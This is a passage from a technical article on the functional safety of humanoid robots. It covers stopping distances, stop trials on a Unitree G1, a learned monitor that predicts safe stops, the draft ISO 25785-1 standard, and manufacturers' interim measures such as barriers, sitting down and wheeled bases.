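The formula also assumes that the hazard stays in place, but a humanoid can walk towards the curtain. If the G1 were moving at 0.5 m/s and took the full 1.1 seconds to stop, it could travel up to another 0.55 m. That would bring the total to about 2.4 m, which is longer than the cell's shorter side of 1.5 m. Ding and colleagues limit the robot's speed and where it may walk, and treat the result as an estimate for positioning the curtain, not as a certified distance.

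Even a response time of 1.1 seconds may be too short, because it includes only 39 ms for the radio link, while the watchdog allows a delay of up to 192 ms before it treats the link as lost. With a 192 ms delay, the response takes about 1.27 seconds and the basic distance grows from 1.76 m to just over 2 m.

None of these distances allows for a fall. A robot as tall as Digit 5 could reach up to 1.8 m further if it toppled towards a person.

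### Twelve stops without a fall

Ding and colleagues report one set of stopping trials, in which they broke the communication link while the robot was moving, the situation in which the earlier Digit fell. They broke the link in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its network cable and stopping the safety PLC. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

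With only twelve trials, the true rate of falls in such stops could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The slowest trial took about 0.1 seconds longer than the watchdog limit, the reception time and the longest measured stop combined. Ding and colleagues consider the results consistent with their timing budget, but a designer would probably want to add a margin.

The plan called for 20 to 30 trials of each scenario, or at least 10 if resources were short. Ding and colleagues have not yet reported results for:

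- a person crossing the light curtain while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down
- an emergency stop while the robot walks or handles the cube
- repeated resets and restarts
- unnecessary stops
- stopping distance at different speeds
- the number of lost radio messages the watchdog can tolerate

The missing results include the system's main purpose, which is to stop the robot when someone walks in.

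### The part without a PFHD

An engineer can use the usual methods to rate every component in the stop chain up to and including the safety PLC. Ding and colleagues have not yet done this calculation for the G1 cell, but they see no obstacle in principle. In the Siemens emergency-stop design that they use for comparison, two monitored contactors with a known PFHD then cut the power. In place of the contactors, the G1 cell uses the software PLC and the walking policy. Neither has a PFHD, a diagnostic coverage figure or a common-cause score, so the safety function as a whole has no Performance Level.

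A safety-rated computer on the robot would solve part of this, because it could receive the stop command reliably and detect its own hardware faults. Someone would still have to show that the walking policy will keep the robot upright on a wet floor or after a person bumps into it. Until then, Ding and colleagues recommend having the robot walk slowly enough to recover its balance, limiting how often it has to make a protective stop, and physically protecting people in case it falls.

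Field experience accumulates slowly too. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if there had been no dangerous falls in that time, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of such falls is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 46 times the ceiling for PL d.

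### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A robot could also avoid situations from which it cannot stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to recognise them on a G1. It estimates the following probability:

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr\big(\exists\, T \le T_{\max}:\ x_T \in X_{\text{terminal}},\ x_t \in X_{\text{safe}}\ \text{for all}\ t \le T \,\big|\, x\big)$$

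Here x is the robot's state when the stop begins. The stop succeeds if the robot reaches a set standing pose within a time limit without falling, hitting anything or exceeding a joint limit. States with a high enough probability of a successful stop play the same role as the recoverable region in a Simplex design, except that a network estimates the boundary.

To collect training data, Sun and colleagues recorded the physical robot as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it across the room and put it down. They loaded the recorded states into a simulator, triggered a stop from each one and noted whether the stop succeeded. They then retrained the network in rounds, sampling more densely where it had made the most mistakes. In simulation, this method used about 40 percent less data than evenly spaced sampling and was nearly as accurate.

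On five new runs recorded on the physical robot, the monitor missed 5.9 percent of the unsafe states and raised a false alarm in 30 percent of the safe ones. The labels for safe and unsafe states came from the simulator, so the test doesn't show how often the physical robot would have stopped successfully.

A designer can trade missed states for false alarms by changing the threshold. These results come from simulation:

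| Threshold | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| 0.51 | 96.5% | 88.3% |
| 0.53 | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 98.9% |

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 percent of unsafe states satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, but this doesn't follow. IEC 61508 lets a SIL 2 function fail in up to one of every hundred cases where it is needed only if it is needed no more than once a year. For machinery, SIL 2 instead limits dangerous failures per hour. If a robot entered an unsafe state once an hour, a monitor that missed 0.6 percent of them would miss one about every 160 hours.

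The monitor's accuracy also depends on conditions. When Sun and colleagues increased the friction in the simulator, the monitor recognised 74.7 percent of unsafe states, down from 88.8 percent, because the robot tripped in ways that were not in the training data. A new floor covering could have a similar effect. The fallback policy that carries out the stop is also a trained network, so the monitor uses one learned component to estimate how well another will perform.

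Three of the Siemens researchers worked on both studies, and the later assessment is more convincing. In it, they write that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable argument about PFHD or diagnostic coverage.

The monitor may be most useful during design. About 35 percent of the states in the evenly sampled data from the physical robot were unsafe. Most of the unsafe cases in this task were collisions rather than falls. The robot's legs stayed still while its upper body hit something on the way to the standing pose. Triggering a stop that moves the robot to this pose whenever the monitor raised an alarm could therefore cause the collision it was meant to prevent. A better fallback would first move the arms clear. Sun and colleagues suggest recovery policies of this kind, but they have not yet connected the monitor to the robot's switching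 logic.

### ISO 25785-1

MIT Technology Review reported that the IEEE Humanoid Study Group, which examined what new standards humanoids need, identified physical stability as the main safety problem. The group's final report, *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), has a separate chapter on stability.

The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots. According to the proposal published by BSI, existing standards leave a gap because ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

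ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also leaves out robots that a person steers continuously by remote control. A second part of the standard will deal with integrating robots into a workplace.

In June 2026, the standard was a committee draft under consultation. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. A parallel European project started in January 2026, according to DIN. The EU Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for well over a year before manufacturers can use the finished standard. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a forecast that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids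 in 2026.

Novanta, a component maker in the working group, says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This approach doesn't rule out learned balance controllers, but each manufacturer may have to work out what evidence a certifier will accept.

### What manufacturers do in the meantime

The most common answer is to put the robot behind a fence. All the humanoids Agility had deployed by mid-2026 worked behind physical barriers, which protect people from a falling robot as well as a moving one. Barriers also remove much of the reason for buying a humanoid. According to Claims Journal, Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with its own plexiglass walls.

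Agility designed Digit 5 to work without barriers. When the robot detects people nearby, it can stop or sit down. Sitting down is probably better if the robot has room, because a robot resting stably on the floor no longer needs its balance controller and can be powered off. Digit already had a Category 1 stop and a safety PLC for functions at PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. But a Category 1 stop solves the problem only if the robot reaches a posture that is stable without power.

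Suppose a balance controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours. If the robot stands for ten minutes until someone resets it, the chance of a fall is about 1 in 6,000. If it takes five seconds to sit down and then switches off, the chance is about 1 in 720,000. The real gain would be smaller, because lowering a heavy body is harder than standing still. Sitting down also does not help if the balance controller has already failed.

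Another option is to build limits into the motor drives. Synapticon, a drive manufacturer, proposes limiting speed and torque in hardware and damping the joints instead of cutting their power. The company says this keeps the robot upright. These limits are much easier to verify than a neural network, and they should make a collision less severe. But damping cannot move a foot into position to stop a fall, so a robot in mid-step would probably still fall, only more slowly.

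Wheels avoid more of the problem. According to Briefly's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*, Rodney Brooks, a founder of iRobot, considers it virtually impossible to certify today's walking robots for areas they share with people. He expects future "humanoids" to use wheels. The base has to be stable without power, since a robot that balances on two wheels would fall over like a walking one. It also has to be wide and heavy enough not to tip over when the robot brakes hard with a raised load. A humanoid upper body on such a base can use the same kind of brakes and contactors as the MiR600.
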